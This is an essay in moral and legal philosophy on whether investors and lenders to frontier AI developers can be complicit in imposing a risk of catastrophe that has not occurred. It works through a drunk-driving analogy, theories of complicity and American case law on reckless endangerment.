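# Complicity in imposing catastrophic risk when no harm has yet occurred

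## What complicity means and where the difficulty lies

Complicity is responsibility for contributing, knowingly or culpably, to a wrong that somebody else commits. Familiar examples involve a harm that has already happened, as when a lookout has helped a burglar empty a safe. Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) development, the training and deployment of the most capable general AI systems, is a harder case. It depends on outside capital, credit and computing power. Critics hold that it exposes everyone to some chance of catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control, but no such catastrophe has happened. If a company wrongs people merely by imposing this risk, its financiers may share in that wrong. If it does not, it is unclear what they could be complicit in.

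### Ana, Ben and Carla

Ana lends her car to Ben. She can see that he is drunk, and she knows that he plans to drive home. On the way he swerves towards the pavement where Carla is walking, narrowly misses her and drives on. Carla has her back to the road and headphones on, and she never finds out.

Ben is the principal, the person or company that commits the wrong to which others contribute. The principal wrong, if there is one, is his drunken drive past Carla. Ana is at most his accomplice. The legal philosopher John Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that the two roles differ in how they affect the world, with accomplices making their difference through principals. Someone who pays a hitman causes a death through the hitman, who is the killer.

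In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin treat complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that is at least potentially causal. People who commit a wrong together are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility for it. Involvement with no causal bearing on the wrong, such as pardoning it long afterwards, is not complicity. Complicity also comes in degrees, so Ana is more complicit if she hands Ben the keys every Friday than if she does it once.

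In the AI case, the developer takes Ben's place and the financier takes Ana's. A financier here is any investor, lender or commercial partner that supplies a developer with capital, credit or computing power. Everyone the technology might harm, which may include the financier, takes Carla's place.

Ben also imposes a risk on Carla by exposing her to a chance of harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) lists five technical meanings of "risk", among them the probability of an unwanted event and that probability multiplied by the event's severity. The difference between these two matters a good deal for catastrophes. Suppose the probability is one in a thousand. The expected loss is a thousandth of a death if the victim would be one pedestrian, but eight million deaths if the victims would be eight billion people.

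Imposing a risk is not always wrong. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, points out that making toast carries a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills the neighbour, yet he regards it as clearly permissible. He contrasts this with playing Russian roulette on someone asleep, which is plainly impermissible even if the chamber turns out to be empty and the sleeper never learns of it.

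The sleeper and Carla both bear a pure risk, meaning an imposed risk that never turns into the harm and that the exposed person may never learn about. Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, discusses a drunk driver and an oblivious pedestrian, a case much like Ana and Carla's but with no one in Ana's role, and makes the victim's ignorance part of the definition. If Carla had seen the car coming, her fright would have been a harm, and it might have explained the objection to the drive. Because she didn't see it, the objection has to rest on something other than injury or fear. Many people have heard that AI might be dangerous, and some are afraid of it, so the AI case is not pure in Rowe's strict sense. The pure case is still the cleaner test of whether imposing a risk can be wrong in itself.

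Recklessness, the last of the basic terms, is the state of mind of someone who consciously takes an unjustified risk of harming others. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, defines it more strictly. Under its definition, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and in doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Someone who should notice such a risk but doesn't is merely negligent. Ana notices the risk, but she might have been negligent instead if she had handed over the keys without looking up from her phone.

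### Why the missing harm matters

Ana's responsibility as an accomplice depends on Ben's. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, explains that in Anglo-American law complicity is a way of becoming liable for another person's crime, not a separate crime. Lawyers call this derivative liability. An accomplice shares in the principal's liability because she culpably contributed to the crime. Under vicarious liability, by contrast, a parent, for example, can be liable for a child's conduct without having done anything wrong.

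A charge of complicity needs a culpable contribution from Ana and a wrong by Ben. Ana's contribution is easy to identify, but whether Ben committed a wrong is open to argument, because Carla walked home unharmed. One reply is that Ben's drive was endangerment, a wrongful imposition of risk that is complete whether or not harm follows. It would then resemble an inchoate wrong such as an attempt, which is complete even if the further wrong never happens. A critic can answer that Ben would have done wrong only if he had hit Carla, and he did not.

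### Five cases

"No harm has occurred" is true of several different situations. The table lists four of them and, for contrast, a fifth in which the harm happens. The examples in the AI column are hypothetical. A training run is the large computation that produces an AI system.

| Case | The car | Financing an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| **1. The help makes no difference** | Ben leaves Ana's keys on the table and drives off in his own car. | An investor's money sits unspent while the developer pays for a dangerous training run out of other funds. |
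| **2. The principal stops in time** | Ben takes Ana's keys, gets behind the wheel, thinks better of it and walks home. | The developer buys computing power with the investor's money, then cancels the dangerous run before it starts. |
| **3. The danger passes** | Ben drives past Carla in Ana's car and misses her. | The developer uses the money to train and deploy a system that, on the evidence available, might cause a catastrophe. None follows. |
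| **4. The harm was never possible** | As in case 3, but steel posts hidden in a hedge turn out to have stood between the road and Carla. The car could not have reached her. | As in case 3, but later research establishes that no system of that kind could have caused a catastrophe. |
| **5. The harm happens** | Ben hits Carla and kills her. | The system causes a catastrophe. |

Case 1 is narrower than it looks, because it excludes help that the principal uses without needing it. Gardner, following English law, holds that help which never actually helps is a failed attempt at assistance. It may be wrong, but it does not make the helper complicit, just as a failed attempt at murder is not murder. If a burglar breaks in with borrowed tools, however, Gardner thinks the lender can be complicit even though the burglar would have managed without them. So if Ben takes Ana's car while his own stands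 at the kerb, the example falls outside case 1. An investor who says that somebody else would have put up the money is usually outside it too, because the developer has spent that investor's money and the claim is only that it was replaceable.

When money is pooled, it is hard to tell whose contribution made a difference. Bazargan-Forward imagines a villain who collects hundreds of small donations from criminals to hire an assassin, and who receives far more than the assassin costs. No single donation was necessary or sufficient, and any one donor's money may have gone unspent. Bazargan-Forward still holds the donors liable for the murder, because one person can authorise another to act on her behalf and so be answerable for what the other does. An AI company's funding round is similar in that nobody can say which investor's dollar paid for which computer. But the donors gave money so that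 someone would die, whereas an investor in AI ordinarily wants a return and would be glad if the risk were zero.

The principal first does something dangerous in case 3. In case 2, Ana's help was useful because Ben had a car he could have driven, but he exposed nobody to a drunk driver. Anyone who thinks Ana acted badly even then must find the fault in her own conduct, because Ben had not yet done what she should not have helped him do.

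Case 4 may not have involved any risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, in ordinary speech, a person who does not know whether a grass snake is poisonous is uncertain but runs no risk of poisoning, because grass snakes have no poison. By that standard, Ben's drive past the hidden posts was not risky for Carla. But case 4 is as risky as case 3 if we measure evidence-relative risk, which is the probability of harm given the evidence available when the act was done. Rowe gives a starker example, in which a woman aims a revolver at a stranger and pulls the trigger, reasonably believing that one of its six chambers holds a live round. The round is a blank, so there was no chance of killing him, although on her evidence the chance was one in six. Rowe concludes that she wrongs him anyway, but denies that the risk itself harms him.

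Ana cannot tell the five cases apart when she hands over the keys. She knows the same things about Ben in all of them, and the cases differ only in what happens later and in the posts, which are hidden in a hedge. A financier deciding today is in the same position. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left in case 5 to hold anyone responsible, so any judgement of those who financed it has to come earlier.

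### Wrongness, blame and liability

We can ask whether an act is wrong, whether the person who did it deserves blame, and whether the law can hold that person liable, and the answers may differ. In *What is an excuse*, Erin Kelly proposes different criteria for judging that an act is wrong and for judging that the agent is to blame for it. A person can therefore have an excuse for a wrong act. If Ben had taken Ana's keys at knifepoint, she would still have contributed to his drive, but few people would blame her.

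Lepora and Goodin's framework gives this a rough algebra, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary, sets out:

blame for complicity = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R stands for the contributor's responsibility, which depends on voluntariness and knowledge. B is the badness of the principal's wrongdoing, C the size of the contribution, and S the extent to which the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery, but her R is zero and so is her blame. If the absence of harm meant that Ben's near miss was not wrong, B would be zero, and so would the first product. The second product would also be zero, because Ana does not want Ben to endanger anyone. The multiplication should not be taken literally, but it shows how much Ana's blame depends on whether Ben did wrong.

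Legal liability is a separate matter, as a real case close to case 5 shows. In February 1958 William Marshall gave his car keys to Neal McClary, knowing that McClary was drunk, and went to bed. McClary drove the wrong way along a Detroit expressway and crashed head on into James Coldiron's car, killing them both. A jury convicted Marshall of involuntary manslaughter, which carried up to fifteen years in prison. The Supreme Court of Michigan set that conviction aside in *People v. Marshall* (1961). Marshall had not counselled the killing or joined in any common enterprise that led to it, and the court refused to let an owner's crime depend on what the driver went on to do. It left him guilty of knowingly permitting a drunk person to drive his car, a minor offence that doesn't require a crash and carries a maximum of ninety days for a first conviction. The court added that holding owners responsible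 for what drivers go on to do might be defensible in civil law, where the usual issue is compensation.

In *Reckless Complicity*, the criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish (1997) considers a father who lends his car to a son he knows to be an inept and wild driver. The son then kills someone with the car. Kadish accepts that most people will find the father less blameworthy than the son. He thinks this justifies a lighter sentence but does not show that the father should escape liability for manslaughter. He adds that he is testing a principle and thinks it would be unwise to extend the criminal law so far in practice.

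The law gives the discussion of AI a worked-out model of moral distinctions. Judges and legal scholars have had to decide, in detail and with consequences for real defendants, how much a helper must know and contribute, and whether it matters that nobody got hurt. Their answers do not imply that investing in an AI company is a crime.

### The questions and the rival views

When an AI developer risks a catastrophe that has not occurred, three questions arise. Is there already a wrong to which others could contribute? Can those who finance the developer be complicit in the risk itself? How much does blame depend on what happens later? The last question is a form of the problem philosophers call moral luck.

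Three views compete:

- There is nothing yet to be complicit in, because complicity requires a causal contribution to a principal wrong, and the wrong that matters would be the catastrophe.
- Endangering people is already a complete wrong, so a financier who culpably helps a developer to do it is complicit now.
- Giving risky help is a wrong of the helper's own, whatever the developer goes on to do with it.

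## The view that there is nothing yet to be complicit in

A sceptic can grant that people who finance AI developers are greedy or imprudent and still deny that they are accomplices. On this view, the wrong that matters is the catastrophe, which has not happened.

The argument combines two claims. The first is that no one can be an accomplice unless the principal does something wrong, and some theories of complicity give this claim a good deal of support. The second is that a principal who endangers people does no wrong until somebody gets hurt. This second claim is about Ben, the principal, rather than Ana, so a theory of complicity can do much less to establish it.

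### Why an accomplice needs a principal wrong

Gardner gives the sceptic the strongest support. He argues that a wrong cannot come "through" someone who made no difference to it. He begins with a remark by Alexander Solzhenitsyn that suggests it can: a courageous person may have to let the lie come into the world but should not let it come through him.

He starts from the thought that each of us answers for our own actions. Only Ben can keep Ben's promises, although other people may have good reason to help him keep them. Likewise, only Ben can refrain from driving drunk, but some of Ana's actions affect whether he drives drunk, and she answers for those actions. So people can do wrong through their own actions, including by contributing to what someone else does.

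Gardner uses "contribution" to mean causal contribution, and so has to explain why Ana, if she helps to bring about a death, is not a second killer. Gardner's answer is that to kill is to cause a death other than by contributing to a killing by someone else. A parent who goes away for a month and leaves a toddler locked in the house without food has killed her, while a parent who fails to stop somebody else from poisoning her has not, though that parent may be complicit. Nobody can torture, coerce or enslave through another wrongdoer either, so a person who brings about one of these wrongs in that way can only be an accomplice to it.

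In *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2008) analyzes complicity as involving two causal contributions. The principal contributes to a result, such as a death. The accomplice contributes to a different result, which is the principal's making that contribution. Complicity therefore requires that the principal commit the wrong, much as killing requires that someone die.

This is why Gardner says of help that has no effect on the principal that it may be wrongful "but it is not complicity". A small effect is enough for him, though, as his treatment of arms dealers shows. A dealer says that if he did not sell the weapons, somebody else would. Gardner replies that the dealer has added his own sales to the world and subtracted those his competitors would have made. The two do not cancel, because he is responsible for his sales and they would have been responsible for theirs. He can appeal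 to the sales he displaced only if he made his own in order to prevent them. Gardner says the same of assistance that the principal could have managed without. It follows that an investor can defend herself by saying that others would have supplied the money only if she invested in order to keep them out.

### Judging help by what it might do

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, set weaker conditions for complicity than Gardner does. The contribution must not be involuntary or accidental. The contributor must know, or be culpable for not knowing, that she is contributing and that what the other person is doing is wrong. She need not share the wrongdoer's purpose or join in. For example, someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop.

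An accomplice's contribution need only be potentially causal. Lepora and Goodin describe a back-up assassin who will fire if the first assassin's gun jams. The first gun works and the target dies, but they still call the back-up's role potentially essential because there was a real possibility that the killing would depend on her.

To grade potential contributions they use, among other things, a ratio that they call centrality. List the ways in which the wrong might come about, each with its probability, and pick out those that could not happen without the contribution. Then:

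centrality = (total probability of the ways that need the contribution) ÷ (total probability of all the ways)

Suppose that when Ana hands over her keys there is a 30 per cent chance that Ben will drive drunk in her car, a 10 per cent chance that he will drive drunk in his own, and a 60 per cent chance that he will not drive at all. The centrality of Ana's help is 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 75 per cent. The figure is the same whatever Ben does, because it depends only on the odds when she hands over the keys. Lepora and Goodin intend this result because they argue that morality is supposed to guide action. They therefore assess a contribution without asking whether it in fact contributed or whether the wrong occurred.

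That makes Lepora and Goodin's account hard for the sceptic to rely on. If hindsight is irrelevant, the badness factor in their formula for blame must depend on the wrong Ana could have expected when she gave Ben the keys, so it is not zero even if Ben changes his mind and never commits a wrong. Lepora and Goodin do sometimes tie the badness of a contribution to the wrong that the other person has done with its aid, which would make the factor zero in that case. A sceptic can object that the expected wrong measures how bad it was of Ana to risk becoming an accomplice, and does not show that she became one. The objection seems right about the word "accomplice", but it does little to reduce Ana's blame, even if that blame needs another name.

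The badness factor also measures how bad the wrong is, not how blameworthy the wrongdoer is. Lepora and Goodin imagine that Sam forces Jim to kill a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim has done the worse thing, but he acted under duress and Sam did not, so Sam is more to blame. If an AI developer could plead that competition left it no real choice, that might excuse the developer without reducing its financiers' blame.

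Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher, departs furthest from Gardner's view. He holds that people who intentionally take part in what others do are accountable for it, whatever difference their own part makes. Lepora and Goodin object that he does not clearly distinguish joining a project from contributing to it from outside. The United States would have contributed from outside, for example, by lending ships to Britain while staying out of the war. The objection matters for investors because they, too, usually contribute from outside.

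Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replies to Gardner. His main example is the US government lawyers whose memoranda gave cover for the abuse of detainees after 2001, but on unfinished wrongs he turns to an Alabama case of 1894. Judge Tally's brothers-in-law, the Skeltons, had set out to kill a man named Ross, and someone had telegraphed a warning to him. Tally wired the telegraph operator not to deliver it, and the Skeltons killed Ross. The court held that Tally's aid was enough if it cost Ross a single chance of life, even if nobody could show that Ross would have taken the chance. Kutz then works through variants of the case:

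- Tally blocks the warning, and a Skelton shoots at Ross but misses.
- A break in the wire stops Tally's telegram, and the Skeltons kill Ross anyway.
- A break in the wire stops Tally's telegram, and Ross leaves town before the Skeltons can find him.

If the Skelton misses, Kutz says, Tally is clearly guilty as an accomplice to attempted murder. If the wire is broken, the common law would not convict him, whether the Skeltons kill Ross without his help or Ross gets away. The *Model Penal Code* would convict him of murder in the first case and attempted murder in the second. Kutz thinks the Code's position is stronger, because Tally did the same thing each time and only luck separates the outcomes. He sees a reason to hesitate when Ross leaves town, though he finds it inconclusive. There is then no criminal act from which Tally's liability could derive, and punishing him looks more like managing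 future danger than responding to a past wrong.

### The five cases again

The table shows what each account implies about Ana in the five cases from the previous section, assuming for now that her state of mind meets that account's standard and that driving drunk past a pedestrian is wrong.

| Case | Gardner | Lepora and Goodin | Kutz |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. The help makes no difference** | Not complicit, because the keys had no effect on Ben. | Complicit if Ben might have used the keys. | Complicit, because help held in reserve is enough. |
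| **2. The principal stops in time** | Not complicit, because Ben did no wrong. | Complicit if only Ana's prospects at the time count. | Probably complicit, with the doubt about a missing principal wrong. |
| **3. The danger passes** | Complicit in the drive. | Complicit in the drive. | Complicit in the drive. |
| **4. The harm was never possible** | Complicit if the drive was wrong despite the posts. | Complicit, because Ana could not have known about the posts. | Complicit if the drive was wrong despite the posts. |
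| **5. The harm happens** | Complicit in the drive and perhaps in the death. | Complicit in the drive and perhaps in the death. | Complicit in the drive and perhaps in the death. |

The accounts disagree almost entirely about cases 1 and 2. Only Gardner's excludes both, and it does so only under certain conditions. Kutz counts some superfluous help as complicity, including money that the principal may need if expenses exceed his own funds, which is very nearly the investor's position in case 1. On Gardner's account, the investor is not complicit if the money had no effect. But a developer with the investor's hundred million dollars untouched in the bank may be willing to spend the last ten million of its other funds on a dangerous training run that it would otherwise have put off. The investor's money has then helped, and the example is no longer case 1. In case 2, Ana avoids complicity on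 Gardner's account only if Ben did nothing wrong by getting behind the wheel. A legislature could make Ana liable in either case by making the giving of help an offence in itself, but that is a different charge from complicity.

In case 3 the accounts agree, and the sceptic's appeal to the missing wrong is much weaker, because Ben has driven all the way home drunk and only a consequence is missing. In his reply to Moore, Gardner distinguishes wrongs that consist in causing a result, such as murder, from wrongs that consist simply in doing something, which criminal lawyers call conduct crimes. He counts driving, threatening and attacking among the actions that have no separate result, because nothing beyond the action itself has to come about. He does not discuss drunk driving, but if it is a wrong of conduct, it is complete once Ben has driven. The result to which Ana contributed, the r₂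 of Gardner's scheme, is Ben's driving home drunk. Her keys made it possible, so she is complicit in it by the strictest of the three accounts.

The sceptic is right that nobody can yet be complicit in an AI catastrophe, because none has occurred. Similarly, in case 3 Ana is complicit in a dangerous drive but not in a killing, because nobody was killed. A critic who says financiers are already complicit must therefore argue that the developer does wrong by risking a catastrophe, and accept that this may be a lesser wrong than causing one.

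### Whether there can be a wrong without harm

To reach case 3, the sceptic needs another premise. The full argument runs:

1. A person can be complicit only in a wrong that somebody else has committed.
2. Exposing people to a risk is not a wrong unless harm follows.
3. No catastrophe has followed from the risks that AI developers have taken.
4. So, as far as catastrophe is concerned, the developers have not yet committed a wrong in which their financiers could be complicit.

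Lepora and Goodin's forward-looking test already casts doubt on premise 1, and Bazargan-Forward gives another reason to doubt that the premise covers everyone we ordinarily call an accomplice. He compares asking a friend to kill an enemy, with a 60 per cent chance that the friend will do it, to building a machine that has a 60 per cent chance of killing the enemy. If the enemy dies, Bazargan-Forward thinks whoever made the request or built the machine is liable on the same basis in both cases, for culpably acting in a way that caused the death. On that view, much of an accomplice's liability does not derive from the principal's. But he leaves open whether she is also liable when the wrongdoer she enabled tries and fails, so his view doesn't settle case 3.

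The argument depends mostly on premise 2. We can't determine from the theory of complicity whether a pure risk wrongs the person exposed to it, but the theory does provide three reasons to suspect that a charge of complicity has no basis when no harm has occurred.

One argument for this view is that no victim has a complaint. Complicity makes people answerable, but it is unclear to whom when Carla has lost nothing. Much writing on the subject also starts from harm. The publisher's description of Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000), for example, presents the subject as our relations as individuals to collective harms. But Kutz later treats Tally as an accomplice even when the bullet misses, so his account does not require harm. He points out that principals can be convicted of attempts and regulatory violations that cause no harm, and he argues that a theory of complicity should allow for this.

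The sceptic can reasonably reply that the Skeltons were trying to kill Ross, which gives him a complaint against them even if they miss, whereas Ben was not trying to hit Carla and AI developers are not trying to cause a catastrophe. This difference is real, so failed attempts cannot settle the matter. Regulatory violations are a closer comparison because they often involve no aim to hurt anyone. A haulage firm that sends out lorries with faulty brakes breaks the rules even if every lorry comes back safely, and a mechanic who knowingly signs false inspection papers has helped it to do so. Someone might still say that the firm has broken a rule without wronging anybody, but that dispute is about the firm. Once we accept that the firm acted wrongly, it would be odd to say that the mechanic cannot be complicit because no road user has come forward.

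Another reason for doubt is that there is nothing to repair. Bazargan-Forward imagines a disabled man who asks someone to clean his front yard. The helper recklessly damages a neighbour's orchids, and the man who asked for the favour is liable for the damage. If the orchids had survived, he would have had no damage to make good. Likewise, Carla has nothing to bill Ana for, and nobody can work out what an investor owes for a catastrophe that did not happen.

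This is sound as a point about compensation, and it limits what a charge of complicity in case 3 could demand. But people also answer for their actions in other ways. Kutz mentions hanging one's head and resolving to do better, and he notes that criminal law serves to express condemnation and prevent harm as well as to respond to it. If Ana lends Ben her car every Friday, the most useful thing she can do after a near miss is not lend it to him the next week. A financier can refuse the next loan or attach conditions to it, and all these responses are more useful before a catastrophe than after one.

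The sceptic's most practical worry is that the charge would condemn all finance of hazardous activity. Banks lend to airlines, car makers, chemical plants and hospitals, all of which expose people to some chance of death. If imposing a risk is enough for a principal wrong, every lender seems to be an accomplice many times over. The worry has some basis in the theory. Kutz observes that almost anything one person does can assist another, so the potential scope of an accomplice's liability is "exceptionally wide and vague". He says that one of the main functions of the mental requirement in law is to narrow that scope, and he sees strong arguments against relaxing the requirement from purpose to knowledge, let alone to recklessness.

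The reply is that complicity requires the principal to impose the risk wrongfully, not merely to impose it, and most lenders to car makers can reasonably say that selling cars that meet safety standards is not wrong. The lender must also meet the mental conditions for complicity, which for Lepora and Goodin include knowing, or being culpably ignorant, that the borrower's conduct is wrong. Even then, the financing may be defensible. Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to a wrong always counts against an act, but the act can still be right on balance. Gardner would sometimes consider the justification before deciding whether the contributor is an accomplice at all. A lender who keeps a badly run chemical plant open because closing it suddenly would be more dangerous might therefore be justifiably complicit for Lepora and Goodin, but not complicit for Gardner.

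A harm requirement would probably also fail to give ordinary lenders the protection that the sceptic wants for them. Cars kill people every day. If harm were what turned a risk into a wrong, car makers would commit a wrong with every fatal crash, and their lenders would be complicit whenever they met the other conditions. Hardly anyone believes this, because making cars is on the whole a justified activity. That justification holds before the first crash as well as after it. A financier of AI development can use the same defence now if the developer's risks are justified. The absence of a catastrophe so far does not excuse financing unjustified risks.

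## The view that one can be complicit in endangerment

Ben commits an offence by driving drunk, whether or not he hits Carla. On the second view of AI finance, the principal wrong is likewise the endangerment, not the catastrophe, and it is complete as soon as the developer has run the risk. Ordinary complicity theory then applies unchanged. Ben has committed a wrong and Ana has knowingly helped him, which is all it takes to be an accomplice to any other wrong.

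For AI the argument runs:

1. Exposing people to a serious risk of harm without adequate justification is wrong, and the wrong is complete once the risk has been run, whether or not harm follows. (Tested in "Does imposing a risk wrong people who are never harmed?" and "Was there a risk if catastrophe was never possible?")
2. Some AI developers expose people to a risk of catastrophe in this way. (Tested in "Is frontier AI development a wrongful imposition of risk?")
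3. Anyone who culpably contributes to another's wrong is complicit in it, and endangerment is no exception. ("The view that risky assistance is wrong whatever the assisted party does" offers a way to do without this premise.)
4. Some financiers culpably contribute to what those developers do. (Tested in "What must a financier know and contribute?")
5. So those financiers are already complicit in endangerment, even if no catastrophe ever follows. ("Does blame depend on whether catastrophe happens?" asks how much they are to blame.)

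Someone who accepts the first two premises will find the third hard to reject. Gardner, Lepora and Goodin, and Kutz all give accounts that imply Ana is complicit in a wrongful drive even if it hurts nobody. A sceptic would have to explain why people can be complicit in theft and killing but not in endangerment. Criminal law is a good place to look for an explanation, because courts have had to decide whether a person can be an accomplice to recklessness.

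### Endangerment as a crime

Before 1962, American statutes punished only particular kinds of risk-taking, such as reckless driving or abandoning a refrigerator in which a child might get trapped. The *Model Penal Code* then proposed a general offence. Under its section 211.2, anyone who "recklessly engages in conduct" that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious injury commits a misdemeanour. By the law professor Daniel Moriarty's count in *Dumb and Dumber* (2010), thirty of the fifty states had enacted such an offence.

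The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person* follows the wording of the *Model Penal Code* almost exactly. New York divides the offence in two. The New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the second degree* makes it a misdemeanour to create a substantial risk of serious physical injury, and its *Reckless endangerment in the first degree* makes it a felony to create a grave risk of death with depraved indifference to human life. Neither requires that anyone get hurt. The Code also has an offence of recklessly risking a catastrophe, which Kadish mentions in passing.

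So the law already treats endangerment as a complete wrong, though usually a lesser one. Under the Code, reckless conduct is a felony if it kills someone but only a misdemeanour if no one is harmed. Moriarty reports that the drafters were uneasy about this gap, since chance often decides whether anyone dies. They kept it mainly in deference to the public's firm belief that results matter.

These statutes show that AI's critics did not invent premise 1. They can't show that it is true, since a legislature may punish conduct to prevent harm without supposing that the conduct wrongs anybody. But they define a clear principal offence, and we can ask who else might be guilty of it.

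### Can anyone intend to help with recklessness?

Section 2.06(3) of the Code requires an accomplice to act "with the purpose of promoting or facilitating the commission of the ...". Reckless people do not aim at the harm they risk, so it can seem incoherent to say that Ana had the purpose of facilitating Ben's recklessness, as if she had planned an accident. Moriarty presses this objection, explaining that purpose and recklessness are different kinds of fault and that accomplice liability for a reckless offence can look contradictory.

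The best answer, and the one Moriarty finds the most intellectually satisfying so far, separates what the principal does from what may result. Ana's purpose in giving Ben the keys is that he drive home. She does not have the purpose that anyone be hurt, but she is reckless about that result, because she can see that he is drunk and hands over the keys anyway.

Ben's state of mind has the same two parts, since he drives on purpose and is reckless about the consequences. If Ana could not combine purpose with recklessness, neither could Ben, and reckless driving would be impossible.

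Section 2.06(4), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Accomplice Liability*, makes this answer a rule. When an offence requires a particular result, such as a death, an accomplice in the conduct that causes the result is an accomplice in the offence if she has the culpability about the result that the offence requires. If Ben had killed Carla and Ana were charged as an accomplice to manslaughter, the prosecutor would have to prove that Ana meant Ben to drive and that she was reckless about somebody's death, but not that she wanted anyone to die.

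Complicity in endangerment requires less, because there is no death or injury for Ana to have been reckless about. Danger might not even count as a "result". If it doesn't, section 2.06(3) applies by itself, and according to the Code's official commentary, it requires a purpose to bring about the criminal conduct. Ana meets that test too, because she means Ben to drive and knows he is drunk.

The Alaska Court of Appeals adopted a stricter rule in 1991, in the case of a wife who had asked her husband to discipline their child, whom he then severely injured. The court held that she could be an accomplice to the assault only if she had intended the serious injury. About ten years later, it heard a case in which two people had fired into a crowd and the state could not prove which of them had hit which victim. The 1991 rule would have required the state to show that each intended the injuries,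 although recklessness was enough for the crime itself, and the court said that its earlier rule had been wrong.

New Hampshire's highest court rejected the two-part answer in 1984, in a case very like Ana's. Etzweiler had lent his car to a friend, Bailey, knowing that Bailey was drunk, and Bailey's driving killed someone. The court held that Etzweiler could not be an accomplice to negligent homicide, because it could not see how he could intentionally aid a crime that Bailey did not know he was committing. That reasoning is somewhat persuasive when the principal is negligent, but a reckless principal is by definition aware of the risk. The same court later allowed accomplice liability for reckless crimes, but still not for negligent ones. The legislature has since rewritten the statute along the lines of the Code, and Moriarty thinks Etzweiler could now be convicted.

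If the New Hampshire distinction is sound, it matters whether an AI developer is reckless or negligent. A developer that had never considered the possibility of catastrophe would be negligent at most, but a developer can hardly claim to be unaware of the risk if it has published warnings about it.

### Two courts on reckless accomplices

The Arizona Court of Appeals dealt with endangerment itself in *State of Arizona v. Manuel Uriarte Garnica* (2004). One night in May 2000, two groups who had been drinking fought in Guadalupe, and somebody started shooting. One bullet killed an eighteen-year-old who lived nearby, another hit a man in the leg, and a third lodged in the bonnet of a passing car with three local residents inside. The opinion reports no injury to those three.

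Manuel Garnica admitted bringing the gun but said his brother Jason had fired every shot while Manuel stood by and passed him ammunition. Jason said Manuel had fired first. The jury convicted Manuel on seven counts. He received twenty years for second-degree murder and two and a quarter years on each of three counts of endangering the people in the passing car, all to run concurrently.

On appeal, Manuel argued that nobody can be an accomplice to a reckless offence, because Arizona law defines an accomplice as someone who intends to promote or facilitate an offence. He had not objected to the jury instructions at trial, so the court looked only for "fundamental error", meaning an error grave enough to make the trial unfair, and it found no error of any kind. It held that a person can be an accomplice to an offence of recklessness if he intentionally promotes or facilitates the principal's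 conduct and is himself reckless in the way the offence requires. Manuel had handed Jason a second clip when the first was empty and Jason was clearly going to keep shooting. He therefore intended to help with the shooting, and he was at least reckless about whether it put people at substantial risk of imminent death. The court expressly declined to decide whether a person can be an accomplice to a crime of negligence.

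This is close to a precedent for the second view, because the court found a basis for holding Manuel liable as an accomplice for endangering three people who seem to have been unhurt. It is imperfect because the same gunfire killed someone, the court discussed the endangerment counts together with the murder and assault counts, and the opinion leaves it unclear whether the jurors thought Manuel had fired the gun or only supplied it. Passing a clip to a man who is shooting at people is also very different from buying shares.

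The Colorado Supreme Court, in *Dante Grissom v. The People of the State of Colorado* (2005), reached a narrower result. After losing to Darrick Love in a dice game in 1999, Shante Cannon refused to pay him. Grissom drove Love around for several days looking for Cannon, and about a week after the game someone shot Cannon dead. A jury convicted Grissom of first-degree murder as Love's accomplice, and he received a life sentence.

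Grissom had asked the trial judge to let the jury consider reckless manslaughter as an alternative to murder, so it was the defendant who wanted the court to recognise reckless complicity. The judge refused, saying that it "logically doesn't make any sense at all" for an accomplice to know that the principal intends an unintentional killing.

The majority sided with him and ordered a new trial. It held that an accomplice to a reckless crime must intend to help the principal do something grossly careless and dangerous, but need not intend the crime itself. It also required, as the Arizona court had not, that the two be engaged in a "common enterprise" to commit some crime and that the accomplice know the principal wants his help for criminal conduct.

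Justice Bender, joined by one colleague, dissented. "One simply cannot intend a result that he does not intend," he wrote. He feared that people with a remote or trivial part in an accident would be convicted of serious crimes, and cited a discussion of spectators at a fatal drag race. If someone's own recklessness causes a death, he said, the state can charge that person with manslaughter directly.

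Bender's logical point is correct but does not decide the case, because the majority did not require Grissom to have intended Cannon's death. The point matters even less for endangerment, which does not require a death. His worry about trivial help is better founded, and financiers could fairly raise it too. A saver whose pension fund holds a few shares in an AI company looks more like one of the spectators than like Manuel Garnica.

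The Arizona court also thought that the *Model Penal Code* allowed accomplice liability for recklessness, while the Colorado majority thought that it did not. Arizona seems to have the better reading. Colorado relied on the Code's examples of a landlord who knows his tenant will open a brothel and a telephone company that knows a bookmaker is using its lines. Those examples concern people who know about the principal's conduct but do not have it as their purpose, whereas section 2.06(4) addresses someone who wants the conduct and is reckless about its consequences.

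Colorado's limit would matter a lot in finance. A venture capitalist who sits on a developer's board and helps plan its next model is plausibly in a common enterprise with it, but a bank that lends at arm's length probably is not. Ana might also escape liability, since the absence of a common enterprise helped clear William Marshall of manslaughter in Michigan.

### When the help itself is reckless

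Ana wanted Ben to drive, but some helpers do not want the principal to do the dangerous thing and merely know that he might. Kadish imagines an employee, ill in bed, who needs some papers from his employer's safe and gives the combination to a man he knows to be a career burglar, aware that the man may come back for the cash. A company that rents out computing power could be in a similar position if it knows that a customer may use the machines for a dangerous training run but would be just as happy if the customer used them for weather forecasts.

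Such people are reckless about whether the principal will do wrong, and the law of complicity generally does not hold them liable. Kadish finds three reasons for this. One is that an accomplice should have the culpability the crime requires. Another is that people should be able to go about their lawful business without worrying about what others might do as a result. The last is an ethic of individualism, according to which other people's actions are their own affair unless we choose to join in them.

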